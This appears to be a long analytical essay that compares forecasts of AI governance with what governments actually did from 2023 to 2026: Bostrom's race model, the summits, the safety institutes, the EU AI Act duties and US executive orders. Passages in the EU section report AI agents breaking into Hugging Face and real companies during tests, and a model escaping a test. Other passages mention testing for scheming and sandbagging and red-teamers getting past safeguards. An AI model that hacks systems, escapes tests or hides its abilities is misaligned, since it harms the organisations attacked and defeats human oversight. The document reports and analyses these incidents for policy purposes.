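| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Contracts that grow into joint oversight | Contracts came early; the government broke with a leading lab | Right about contracts, wrong about harmony |

The soft nationalization forecast fits the record best, even allowing for the many methods of control it listed, which made a partial match more likely. Officials have only talked about ownership, and have relied on contracts, procurement law and export controls. The forecast was less accurate in expecting government control to grow steadily. The US government dropped a mandatory reporting requirement in 2025 and replaced it with voluntary tests in 2026. In the same month that it introduced the tests, it cut off foreign users'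 access to two products with a single letter. Cheng and Katzke imagined a government working out how much control its security required, but the government has often acted in response to a grievance or a deadline, and courts have undone part of what it did.

Aschenbrenner's forecast runs to the end of 2028. It would look more accurate than theirs if two or more leading labs merged under a federal contract, if Congress funded a single AGI program, or if a lab's core researchers moved to a government site. An order under the Defense Production Act forcing a company to train or hand over a model would be weaker evidence for his forecast, because it could apply to one company at a time. Discovering that China had stolen a leading model would probably make all of these more likely, and Aschenbrenner named such a discovery as a likely trigger.

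If the full appeals court throws out the remaining designation and developers stop submitting their models for voluntary tests, the federal government will have less control over the labs than it had in the summer of 2026, and "soft nationalization" will seem too strong a term for what happened.

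## The expectation of a treaty or an uncontrolled race

A state that took over its own AI companies would still have no power over companies in other countries. Writers who considered that problem before 2023 mostly imagined that governments would either race until someone built superintelligence or caused a disaster, or bind themselves through a treaty, a joint project or an authority with power over every country.

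From 2023 to 2026, governments took a course between a treaty and an uncontrolled race. They held four summits, signed non-binding declarations, and set up small public institutes to test AI models.

### Why a race makes everyone careless

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* makes the best-known case for collaboration. According to *Superintelligence 28*, an online reading group's notes on that part of the book, the case starts from the idea that if several projects are close to success and the first to succeed gains a great deal, all of them may sacrifice safety for a better chance of winning. Bostrom sketched a model of this, which he also developed with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman. In a simple version, each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its speed is *c* − *s*, the fastest team wins, and the winner's AI is safe with probability *s*.

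Suppose two teams are equally capable, know it, and value only a safe victory. If both choose a safety level of 0.8, each wins half the time, so its chance of a safe victory is 0.4. A team that cuts its safety to 0.79 wins every time and raises that chance to 0.79. Its rival then has the same reason to go to 0.78, and the cuts continue down to zero. A team with a capability lead of 0.5 can set its safety just below 0.5 and still beat a rival that takes no precautions, and a larger lead would let it keep more safety.

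One objection in the reading group's notes is that a team that takes no safety precautions would win only a ruined world, so it would often prefer a smaller chance of winning a better one. That is right when teams are unsure how capable their rivals are, because a small cut in safety then only slightly raises a team's chance of winning. It doesn't help two teams that know they are equally capable.

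Bostrom thought collaboration would slow AI development, spread ideas about safety and share the benefits more fairly. He wanted it to begin early, while nobody knew who would gain most, but expected that few people would think it important then. He therefore proposed starting with the principle that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity. A joint international project might come later, and might need to be almost completely cut off from the outside world.

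Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, replied in the same notes that a secretive international project makes less sense if building AI is a long, incremental process. He also doubted that safety and capability were separate, since customers might reward careful companies. He has been largely right on the first point. AI has advanced through a series of commercial products, and by the time governments met in 2023 it was fairly clear who was ahead. A UN panel found in 2026 that the United States had roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent. A country that far ahead has little reason to agree to equal shares.

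### Treaties, inspectors and a world authority

In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) surveyed proposals for dealing with that risk. The most detailed regulatory plan they found was a treaty designed by Grant Wilson. Under the treaty, a body of experts would decide whether there was a "reasonable level of concern" about AGI or another dangerous line of research. If they agreed that there was, states would have to regulate the research or even temporarily prohibit it.

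Shulman suggested that AI could enforce such agreements. Machine inspectors could have unlimited access to a country's secrets if they could report only treaty violations. That might support a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. *AI 2027* later described a similar arrangement, in which the American and Chinese AI systems design a common successor to enforce a deal between their governments.

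The survey lists many reasons to expect failure. A single country that stays out could cause a catastrophe, and limits on some countries might encourage others to speed up. AGI might also be easier to hide than a nuclear program. Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt thought governments would act only after an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that made it obvious that AGI was possible. They thought full AGI might then arrive before diplomats could finish a treaty. Sotala and Yampolskiy still supported regulation, mainly because they considered an arms race one of the worst possible outcomes. They also noted that cutting-edge research tends to need large investments that outsiders can detect. This is true of frontier models.

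In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) asked what good policy would require if superintelligence were coming. One requirement is "conditional stabilization", the ability to prevent a catastrophic failure of global coordination in time if one would otherwise occur. That could require a singleton (a single decision-making authority for the world), intensive global surveillance or strict suppression of dangerous knowledge. They also wanted a way to impose global arrangements much faster than countries negotiate and ratify treaties or, failing that, to slow AI down until ordinary procedures could keep up. These are conditions for a good outcome, not forecasts, so the lack of a world authority in 2026 doesn't refute them.

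Both endings assume that states will see advanced AI as decisive for their power, and that only binding control can restrain a state that believes this. Other researchers had questioned both assumptions. *Against racing to AGI* questions whether the winner of a race could completely dominate the losers; if it could not, winning would be worth less. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, showed mathematically that rivals can sometimes keep a pact without a higher authority to enforce it. The country that is behind gives up one dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return, so both do better by keeping the bargain. But when the prize for coming first is large, this works only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small.

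At least one proposal came close to what governments later did. *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process* (Perry and Uuk, 2019) describes a 2018 plan by Olivia Erdélyi and Judy Goldsmith for an international forum that would discuss AI and help set standards, relying on "soft law", meaning norms that no court enforces. The plan was not about AGI, which may be why it had so little influence on the scenarios.

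### Four summits

| Summit | Who attended | What they signed | Who held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | A small group of ministers, executives and researchers | A declaration by 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | No government of note |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders by video, ministers in person, AI companies | A leaders' declaration by ten countries and the EU; a ministers' statement by 27 countries and the EU; commitments by 16 companies | China, which attended the ministers' session |
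| Paris, February 2025 | More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries | A statement on inclusive and sustainable AI by about 60 countries, including China and India | The United States and Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Leaders, executives and a very large public trade fair | A declaration by more than 80 countries, including the United States, China and Britain | No major AI power |

The Bletchley Declaration warned of the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Remarkably, both the United States and China signed this warning, but it required nothing of them. On the summit's second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading companies that public bodies should help test new models before release. The summit also commissioned a scientific report on AI risks, led by Yoshua Bengio.

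The Seoul summit produced the most specific promises of the four. Ministers agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, such as a model that could evade human oversight or help someone make chemical weapons. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's Zhipu, promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit. In its framework, each company was to state the levels at which it would consider risks intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels.

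That last promise resembles a small voluntary treaty, but each company set its own limits and judged its own compliance. A few months later, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) observed in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that there was little agreement even on what counted as a safety framework. Several of the 16 companies missed the deadline, and nobody penalized them.

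In Paris the host, President Emmanuel Macron, wanted to talk about investment, and announced €109 billion of planned spending on AI in France. The summit's statement was mostly about access, jobs, energy use and market concentration, with safety as one aim among many. Vice President Vance told the delegates that he had come to discuss AI's opportunities, not its safety, and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. The United States did not sign the statement. Britain, which had started the series of summits, also refused, but for nearly the opposite reason, saying that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions about national security.

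India renamed the event the AI Impact Summit and focused on bringing AI to poorer countries. The Indian conglomerates Reliance and Adani each announced plans to invest $100 billion or more. The United States signed the declaration this time, although Michael Kratsios, who led its delegation, said that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. It could do both because the declaration was voluntary and created no authority, which also makes signatures a poor measure of cooperation. The summits gained supporters as their safety commitments weakened.

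### Institutes that test models

Few of the scenarios included anything like an AI safety institute, where civil servants examine a company's unreleased model at its invitation and send back their findings. The scenarios instead featured regulators who could stop a project, spies who watched it, or officials who ran it.

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit, but neither can order a company to hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) stress in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the British institute still depends on the goodwill of the leading companies three years after its founding.

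A test before release therefore starts with the company agreeing to give the institute access to a nearly finished model, sometimes with its safeguards switched off so that testers can also measure abilities the safeguards would hide. Over days or weeks, the testers ask it questions about biology or chemistry, have it attack practice computer networks, and try to get around its restrictions. They compare the results with those of older models and report to the company, which decides what to fix and when to release. In November 2024 the British and American institutes published their first joint test of this kind, on a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American testers got around its safeguards in most cases using publicly known methods.

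The institutes publish only part of what they learn. The British institute publishes some test reports, research papers and surveys of trends, and releases its testing software for free, but full details of how to make a model do something dangerous would help people who want to cause harm. Canada's institute has argued for being as open as possible about methods, except for sensitive material on weapons and hacking.

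In one of its 2026 evaluations, the British institute, UK AISI, compared the hacking abilities of leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, with those of closed models, which companies keep on their own computers. Two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months, so its midpoint fell by roughly a third.

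In terms of Bostrom's model, a leading company could spend only about those months on extra safety before others caught up, at least in hacking. The true lead may be larger, since companies have unreleased models that are better than their public ones. But anyone negotiating a pact would need an estimate like this, and hardly any government could have produced one in 2022.

### New names

Three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not bias or freedom of speech. The change was smaller than it sounded, because the institute had already been testing AI models for hacking and biological weapons risks, and it continued to study whether people could lose control of AI. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on making AI systems behave as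 intended.

The American institute changed more when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. He complained that national security had been used as a cover for censorship and regulation. Lutnick kept the center's job of testing models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but also told it to assess foreign AI and guard against foreign regulation of American products. That September, the center reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones, and that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions.

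CAISI did gain access to more companies. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, adding to its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. It also says it is unclear whether CAISI's work will be connected to the separate scheme in Executive Order 14409. By November CAISI had no leader and was being drawn closer to the White House, according to Euronews' *US centre for AI safety left leaderless* (2026).

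The institutes' international network changed in a similar way. Nine countries and the EU founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. By early 2026 it was called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes the network's new focus as the science of testing. Members agreed that tests should have clear objectives and be repeatable by others, and that reports should disclose uncertainty. They did not agree on whether every test should be based on a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm.

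The practical work continued. Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* announces the results of members' joint tests, one on how models perform in different languages and one on AI agents. In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It covers how to choose tests, make results comparable, bring out a model's full ability and keep records, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). In October, Britain and Canada agreed to share information about frontier risks and explore coordinated evaluations (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026).

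All this makes it easier for governments to agree on what a model can do, but it doesn't commit them to act on a dangerous result. China isn't a member of the network, and the American center, CAISI, said in a February 2026 statement from its parent agency, NIST (2026), that it would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" there.

### Washington, Beijing and the United Nations

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most for a race, began to talk seriously outside the summit series. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, their governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and scheduled a separate dialogue on AI for November, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).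 CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" rather than artificial intelligence.

On November 19 they met again in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they discussed superintelligence without defining it, and that the United States had tightened its controls on advanced chips just before the meeting. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). That is broader than the 2024 nuclear agreement, but "involved" is weaker than "control", and neither government has explained how the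 other could check compliance.

Trump opposed global rules for AI on the same trip, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two countries are also building separate international groups. Tanner and colleagues count 29 countries that have signed an agreement to create China's World AI Cooperation Organization, and 24 signatories to Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals.

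The nearest thing to a world forum is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where all 193 member states met in Geneva in July 2026. It has a mandate for only one more session. A panel of 40 scientists presented evidence there, but the panel's chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they feared politicizing the science.

In the consultations before the Geneva meeting, governments were the only group to rank building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. This is evidence against the premise that states will see AI mainly as a decisive weapon. The United States and China may see it partly that way, but most governments seem more afraid of being left out.

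### Ceremony or groundwork

Critics can fairly call most of this ceremonial. No country has given up a training run, a chip purchase or a military project because of a summit declaration, and AI safety, the subject of the Bletchley Park summit, took up less and less of the later meetings. The institutes can identify a danger in a model, but the company can still release it. A skeptic might add that testing done with the companies' cooperation makes a race look supervised when it isn't.

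The opposing argument is based on how people used the results. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the British institute highly effective. They say it found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and brought top technical talent into government for less than companies pay. In Seoul, companies voluntarily promised to publish safety frameworks, and California's SB 53 later made this a legal duty for large developers. Bengio's report helped give later bodies a common list of dangers, and Trump's officials could build on existing testing agreements when they became worried about hacking in 2026.

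Perry and Uuk had criticized AI researchers for proposing policies without asking how a government would come to adopt them. They argued that it can be sensible to begin with modest measures, such as an advisory body, that face little political resistance and make later measures easier to adopt. A testing institute fits that description, while Wilson's treaty would have needed many governments to accept a very burdensome obligation at the start.

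The groundwork argument is convincing for the institutes and the company commitments, but much less so for the summits after Seoul. It also doesn't explain the channel between Washington and Beijing, which came from meetings between the two presidents that also dealt with tariffs and rare earths. China had no part in the institutes' network.

The pessimists underestimated how much attention governments would pay to the risks of AI. In 2023 governments on both sides of the rivalry acknowledged in writing that AI could cause a catastrophe, and in 2026 their leaders were discussing superintelligence. There was action too, but all of it was voluntary and almost none of it was the kind that the scenarios described. Erdélyi and Goldsmith's soft-law forum is closer to what happened than either a treaty or an uncontrolled race.

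So far, the pessimists have been right that governments' measures are inadequate. Soft law has not visibly restrained anyone, so the premise that only binding control can restrain a state still stands. A treaty also remains possible, since many of its supporters expected states to accept firm limits only when superintelligence seemed close. But Goertzel and Pitt's worry about timing looks justified. Almost four years passed between the release of ChatGPT and the agreement on a channel for incidents, and a channel is far easier to negotiate than a treaty with inspections.

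The institutes survived changes of government in both Britain and the United States, which their critics might not have expected. Both kept their testers but dropped the word "safety" from their names. The summits also continued, although the last two were much larger than the first and had a different subject. The institutes' access to models is less secure, because a company can legally withdraw it.

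## The missing middle: EU rules for general-purpose models

A company that sells AI models in the European Union can't opt out of supervision in this way. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand access to a model and fine a developer that refuses. A developer still doesn't need permission to train or release a model.

The EU rules for general-purpose models are ordinary regulation. They let development continue but give developers duties such as testing, keeping records and reporting accidents. They are stricter than the voluntary tests of Executive Order 14409 and looser than a licensing requirement. Governments regulate many risky industries like this, but AI scenarios hardly ever included this approach.

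### Subpoenas and summits

In *AI 2027*, Congress acts mainly in October 2027, when a leaked memo about OpenBrain's newest model makes headlines and members issue subpoenas. Neither of the scenario's endings depends on a law from Congress. European leaders accuse the United States of creating a rogue AGI and hold summits to demand a pause, but they don't get one. OpenBrain has promised to share models with Britain's testing institute before deployment, but it counts only public releases as deployment, so the British government learns nothing about the models OpenBrain uses internally.

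The earlier texts contain little on this subject. Hobbhahn describes token laws, Kokotajlo describes patchy rules on AI propaganda, and Aschenbrenner mentions Britain and NATO as partners in an American-led alliance.

There are decent reasons for a scenario to leave out the EU. Semafor names only one European firm, Mistral, as near the frontier, and puts Europe's computing power for AI at a fraction of the 25 gigawatts in the United States. A story about who builds superintelligence first will follow the companies that might build it. Rules made for products may fail to restrain a race, since a lab that keeps its best model for its own research has no product to regulate. Legislation is also slow. The Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models more than five years after proposing the Act, while the decisive events of *AI 2027* take less than a year.

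The argument about speed is weaker than it looks because it applies only to laws that don't exist yet. If a takeoff begins in 2028, the European rules will already be in force.

Ordinary regulation does have a place in a rival account of the future, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, the same month as *AI 2027*. They cite the AI Act as one of the rules that slow the spread of AI where errors have serious consequences. But they reject the idea of a fast takeoff and oppose drastic measures based on fear of superintelligence. Writers who expected superintelligence rarely asked what an ordinary law could do, so most discussion of the subject came from writers who didn't expect it.

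Even a scenario about Europe can leave the decisions to Washington. *Europe 2031*, a later story inspired by *AI 2027*, has a scene set in March 2031 in which six people in Washington are deciding Europe's future. A French policy worker waits down the corridor and suspects that nothing she said will matter.

### How a product law came to cover frontier models

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted uses of AI by risk. It banned a few, such as social scoring, placed heavy duties on "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications or scoring people for credit, and left most others alone. The proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. As Brundage and Ball recall in *On the EU AI Code of Practice*, "AI" before 2022 largely meant narrow systems, such as software that checks goods in a factory.

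A general-purpose model fits badly into such a scheme, because the same model can write a poem or screen job applicants, and its developer may not know which use a customer intends. Officials noticed this before ChatGPT existed. The member states' drafts mentioned general-purpose AI from late 2021, at first mainly to exempt it, and the Future of Life Institute was among the groups that lobbied to include it. ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, six days before the member states agreed on a common position that left the details of any duties for later. The European Parliament had more time to react, and in June 2023 it voted for duties on companies that develop "foundation models", as people then called the large models behind chatbots.

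In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper opposing binding rules for general-purpose models. It proposed that developers follow codes of conduct instead, initially without penalties. France wanted to protect Mistral, and Germany had a promising developer of its own, Aleph Alpha. Parliament's negotiators insisted on binding duties, and they reached a deal with the member states on December 8 after three days of talks.

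The deal placed light duties on all general-purpose models and heavy ones only on the largest, those above a computation threshold that no Mistral model was known to have reached. The three governments also got a code, but it explains how to meet legal duties and does not replace them.

A legislature obtained binding rules for frontier models against the wishes of the EU's three largest economies. Scenarios that depicted a government as a president and a few advisers included nobody who could do that. ChatGPT made the rules much more likely, but it helped that legislators were already considering a bill, as Kingdon's account of policy windows would suggest. Without one, the Commission would have had to start drafting in 2023.

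### Two tiers and a code

*From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) divides the duties into two tiers. The first covers every general-purpose model, which in practice means any model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, a threshold cited by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The developer must keep technical documentation, explain the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Developers that release a model openly are exempt from some of these duties.

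The second tier covers models with "systemic risk", roughly meaning they are capable enough to do large-scale harm across the EU. The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. Developers of these models must also test them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

The Act leaves open how to do these things, so independent experts, including Bengio, wrote a Code of Practice. More than 1,400 interested parties contributed, according to Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission published the code on July 10, 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that shows it obeys the Act in some other way can expect closer scrutiny.

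Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice, according to Joana Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories, although the Act also binds Chinese companies that offer their models in Europe.

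### A model that crosses the threshold

Suppose a company plans to train a model with 150 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on 12 trillion tokens (fragments of words). A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token:

6 × (1.5 × 10^11) × (1.2 × 10^13) ≈ 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP

That is just above the threshold. A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on the same text, would need about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and only the lighter duties would apply. If the company has signed the Code, the larger model brings the following work:

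1. **Notification.** The company can do this sum before training begins, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that it will cross the line. It may argue that its model is too far behind the frontier to pose a systemic risk. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties fall away.
2. **A safety framework.** The company describes how its models could cause a disaster in each of four areas, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber offense, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It defines levels of risk, chooses safeguards for each, and forecasts when its models will reach the next level.
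3. **Testing.** Before release, the company's staff and normally also outside evaluators try to bring out the model's dangerous abilities. They check whether it schemes, or deliberately does badly on tests.
4. **A report.** The company sends the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It includes its security measures and the standing instructions it gives the model.
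5. **Follow-up.** After release, the company watches for serious incidents and reports them within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

The AI Office does not approve the model at any of these steps, but it can intervene. Its powers range from requesting information to having a model withdrawn from the market, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore 3 percent of turnover for any company with a turnover above €500 million.

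The third step resembles the tests for deception that Barnett expected the United States to require. The readers who doubted him underestimated how technical government demands could become.

### Objections and a partial retreat

Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that Europe was going down the wrong path on AI, and that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Google signed, but warned that the rules could slow Europe's AI development, expose trade secrets and depart from existing copyright law. xAI also objected to the copyright chapter. Most of these complaints were about paperwork, secrecy and training data. Several of these companies had already adopted voluntary safety policies that resembled the Code's chapter on severe risks.

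European companies complained as well. In the same month, more than 40 chief executives, including those of Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in applying the Act's rules for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause, but four months later the Commission proposed one for the high-risk rules in a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, which has been in force since July 2026.

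| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for new general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models already on the market in August 2025 | August 2, 2027 | Unchanged |
| Duties for high-risk systems | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems built into regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
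| Ban on AI systems that make non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |

Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems and the ban. While the amendments were still being negotiated, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that the delay did not directly affect the office's powers over general-purpose models. Those powers began on schedule.

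The EU therefore postponed the older part of the law, about uses of AI, and kept the part it had added for the most capable models. This was partly because companies with high-risk systems were still waiting for technical standards that would tell them how to comply, whereas developers of general-purpose models had had the Code for a year. The high-risk rules also impose costs on a great many European banks, employers and manufacturers, while the heaviest duties for general-purpose models affect a handful of companies, most of them American.

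That helped the EU defend its rules for large models at home but made them harder to defend abroad. After Brussels announced an €890 million fine for Google under a separate law on digital markets, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with severe consequences. Researchers and campaigners wrote to the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, urging her to use the new AI powers anyway.

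### The first months of enforcement

In the year before August 2026, the AI Office could only talk to developers about how they were meeting their duties. The Commission says it still prefers to try such talks first, and it reserves its formal powers for cases where they are not enough.

The rules had their first large test in July, when an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share models, during security testing. OpenAI notified the EU under the Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The duty to report therefore worked at least once, even before anyone could be fined for ignoring it. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained that Europe had otherwise been silent about the attack.

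On August 24 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk, according to the lawyer Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than 30 companies and mostly concerned safety and copyright. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes them as a preliminary step that could lead to a formal investigation.

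By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organizations. But Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) notes doubts about whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. Google had meanwhile disclosed that one of its Gemini models got into the systems of three real companies during a similar test. Joana Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) reports that legal experts were questioning how far the Commission's powers extend.

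The text of the Act gives some support to both sides. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but it also requires developers of the riskiest models to assess dangers that may come from "the development" of a model, as well as from its sale or use. The second provision seems to apply if the tested model is an early version of something the company later sells, while the exemption looks stronger if the company never sells it. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain left the British government uninformed through the same kind of gap, which is one of the scenario's more perceptive details.

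Staffing is another limit. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*, describes a new team of 38 people and calls the effort one of the most aggressive regulations the technology sector has faced. Joana Soares reports that the AI Office had 145 staff in July, including 34 in its compliance team and 38 working on AI safety, and that the Commission had asked for 38 more. The think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Even if the EU budget funded all the new posts and both existing teams worked only on this supervision, the office would have 110.

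Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter to von der Leyen, thought the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. Four months in, the Commission has asked many questions but apparently has not fined anyone under these rules, so nobody knows yet whether it would punish a leading American developer. EU investigations of large technology companies usually take much longer than four months, so the lack of fines is not obviously a failure.

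### Help that may not last until a takeoff

The EU's rules for general-purpose models have almost no part in *AI 2027*, but the group behind the scenario came to think well of them. In September 2025 the AI Futures Project published *The world's first frontier AI regulation is surprisingly thoughtful*, in which Miles Kodama argues that the Code could make companies better prepared for a takeoff. In *AI 2027* the leading company may have only weeks to decide whether to hand its research to an AI it doesn't understand. Kodama would like companies to settle how much risk they will accept before they face such a decision, while none of them knows which answer will suit it best.

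He also values the requirements that go beyond the companies' voluntary commitments. When he wrote, no company's safety policy covered all four of the Code's areas of risk. Companies must now also tell the AI Office when they expect their models to become more dangerous, which they can predict better than most.

Companies' tests and safety policies must be "at least state-of-the-art", which Kodama takes to mean roughly as good as those of their peers. He hopes that when one company improves, the others will be obliged to catch up. This requires some company to improve first. If every leading company cut back its testing under pressure from rivals, as in Bostrom's model of a race, a standard based on what peers do would let the AI Office demand little of them.

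Kodama doubts that Europe can decide the outcome and thinks only the United States could make the world ready for AGI. He expects the most advanced models to become very expensive to serve to the public and increasingly valuable for speeding up a company's own research. Companies would then release fewer of them in Europe and send fewer reports to Brussels. A fine of 3 percent of turnover would not deter a company staking everything on AGI, which could refuse to pay, claim a national security exemption, or leave the European market.

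The events of 2026 partly support this forecast. Anthropic did withhold Mythos Preview, but for safety reasons, and it was selling a comparable model by June. The leading companies still want European customers, so the Commission still has leverage. The break-ins are better evidence for Kodama's concern, because they happened during companies' internal tests, where European law is least certain.

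Some of the benefits could outlast that leverage. Kodama expects companies to keep their risk assessments, and probably their safety teams, after they stop fearing fines, because frightened executives would have their own reasons to want them. An American president who had to decide quickly could also ask for the forecasts and security plans that the companies had already written for the EU.

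## The expectation of one government with a steady course

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had already required the developers of the largest models to report similar information to the federal government. Trump canceled it less than fifteen months later, when the models were considerably more capable.

Few AI scenarios allow for such an episode, because most rest on the unstated premises that a government acts as a single agent with one opinion about AI and that its control only tightens once it grasps the danger.

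In his 2023 forecast, Barnett expected rules to become stricter and broader as AI capabilities rose, and he wrote about what governments and regulators would do without asking which party would be in charge of them. One reader who agreed with him thought that AI had permanently become a political issue. Aschenbrenner expected the US government to "wake from its slumber", and in his account it stays engaged from then on. In *AI 2027*, the White House goes from being OpenBrain's customer to overseeing it within about a year.

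*AI 2027* departs from the single-agent premise at one point, when its two endings split over a vote in the committee that oversees OpenBrain. Elections matter much less. In the hopeful ending, the sitting vice president wins in 2028 and policy continues.

A story with a dozen quarreling agencies would be hard to read, and a takeoff that lasts a year may not include an election. But a short timeline doesn't explain why Barnett expected a steady course, because his forecast about rules against deception ran to 2035, a period that includes three presidential elections.

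### One crisis, explained three times

In *Essence of Decision* (1971), the political scientist Graham Allison showed how much treating a government as a single agent leaves out. He explained the 1962 Cuban missile crisis three times, using a different model of government each time.

- **The rational actor.** A government is like a person who has goals, weighs the options and picks the best one. Most people use this model without noticing when they say that "Washington" wants something.
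- **Organizational process.** A government is a set of large organizations, and each does what it has routines for. American analysts recognized the missile sites in Cuba partly because Soviet crews had laid them out as they did at home, with little camouflage. A single agent who wanted secrecy would not have done that.
- **Governmental politics.** Officials with different jobs and interests bargain, and the result may be something that none of them proposed. Several of President Kennedy's advisers first wanted air strikes, and the naval blockade came out of days of argument.

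In 2023 the US government thought large training runs risky enough to require reports. In 2025 it saw the reports as an obstacle, and in 2026 it asked to see new models before release. This policy on frontier models would be hard to understand if one person had made it. AI became more capable throughout, so new information about the technology can't easily explain the change in 2025.

Allison's other two models do better, but they also need to account for changes in who takes part. The crisis he studied lasted thirteen days under one president, so he could treat the participants as fixed. In January 2025, a change of administration replaced most of the people doing the bargaining.

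### What Biden's order required

Executive Order 14110 gave more than 50 federal bodies over 100 tasks, on subjects from civil rights to visas for skilled workers. Its duties for developers of the most powerful models took up only a few paragraphs. The text in the Federal Register (2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring three kinds of information from these companies:

- what they were training or planning to train, and how they protected the work from spies and hackers;
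- who owned and held each model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, and how the company secured them;
- how the model did in tests of dangerous abilities, including help with biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, and copying itself.

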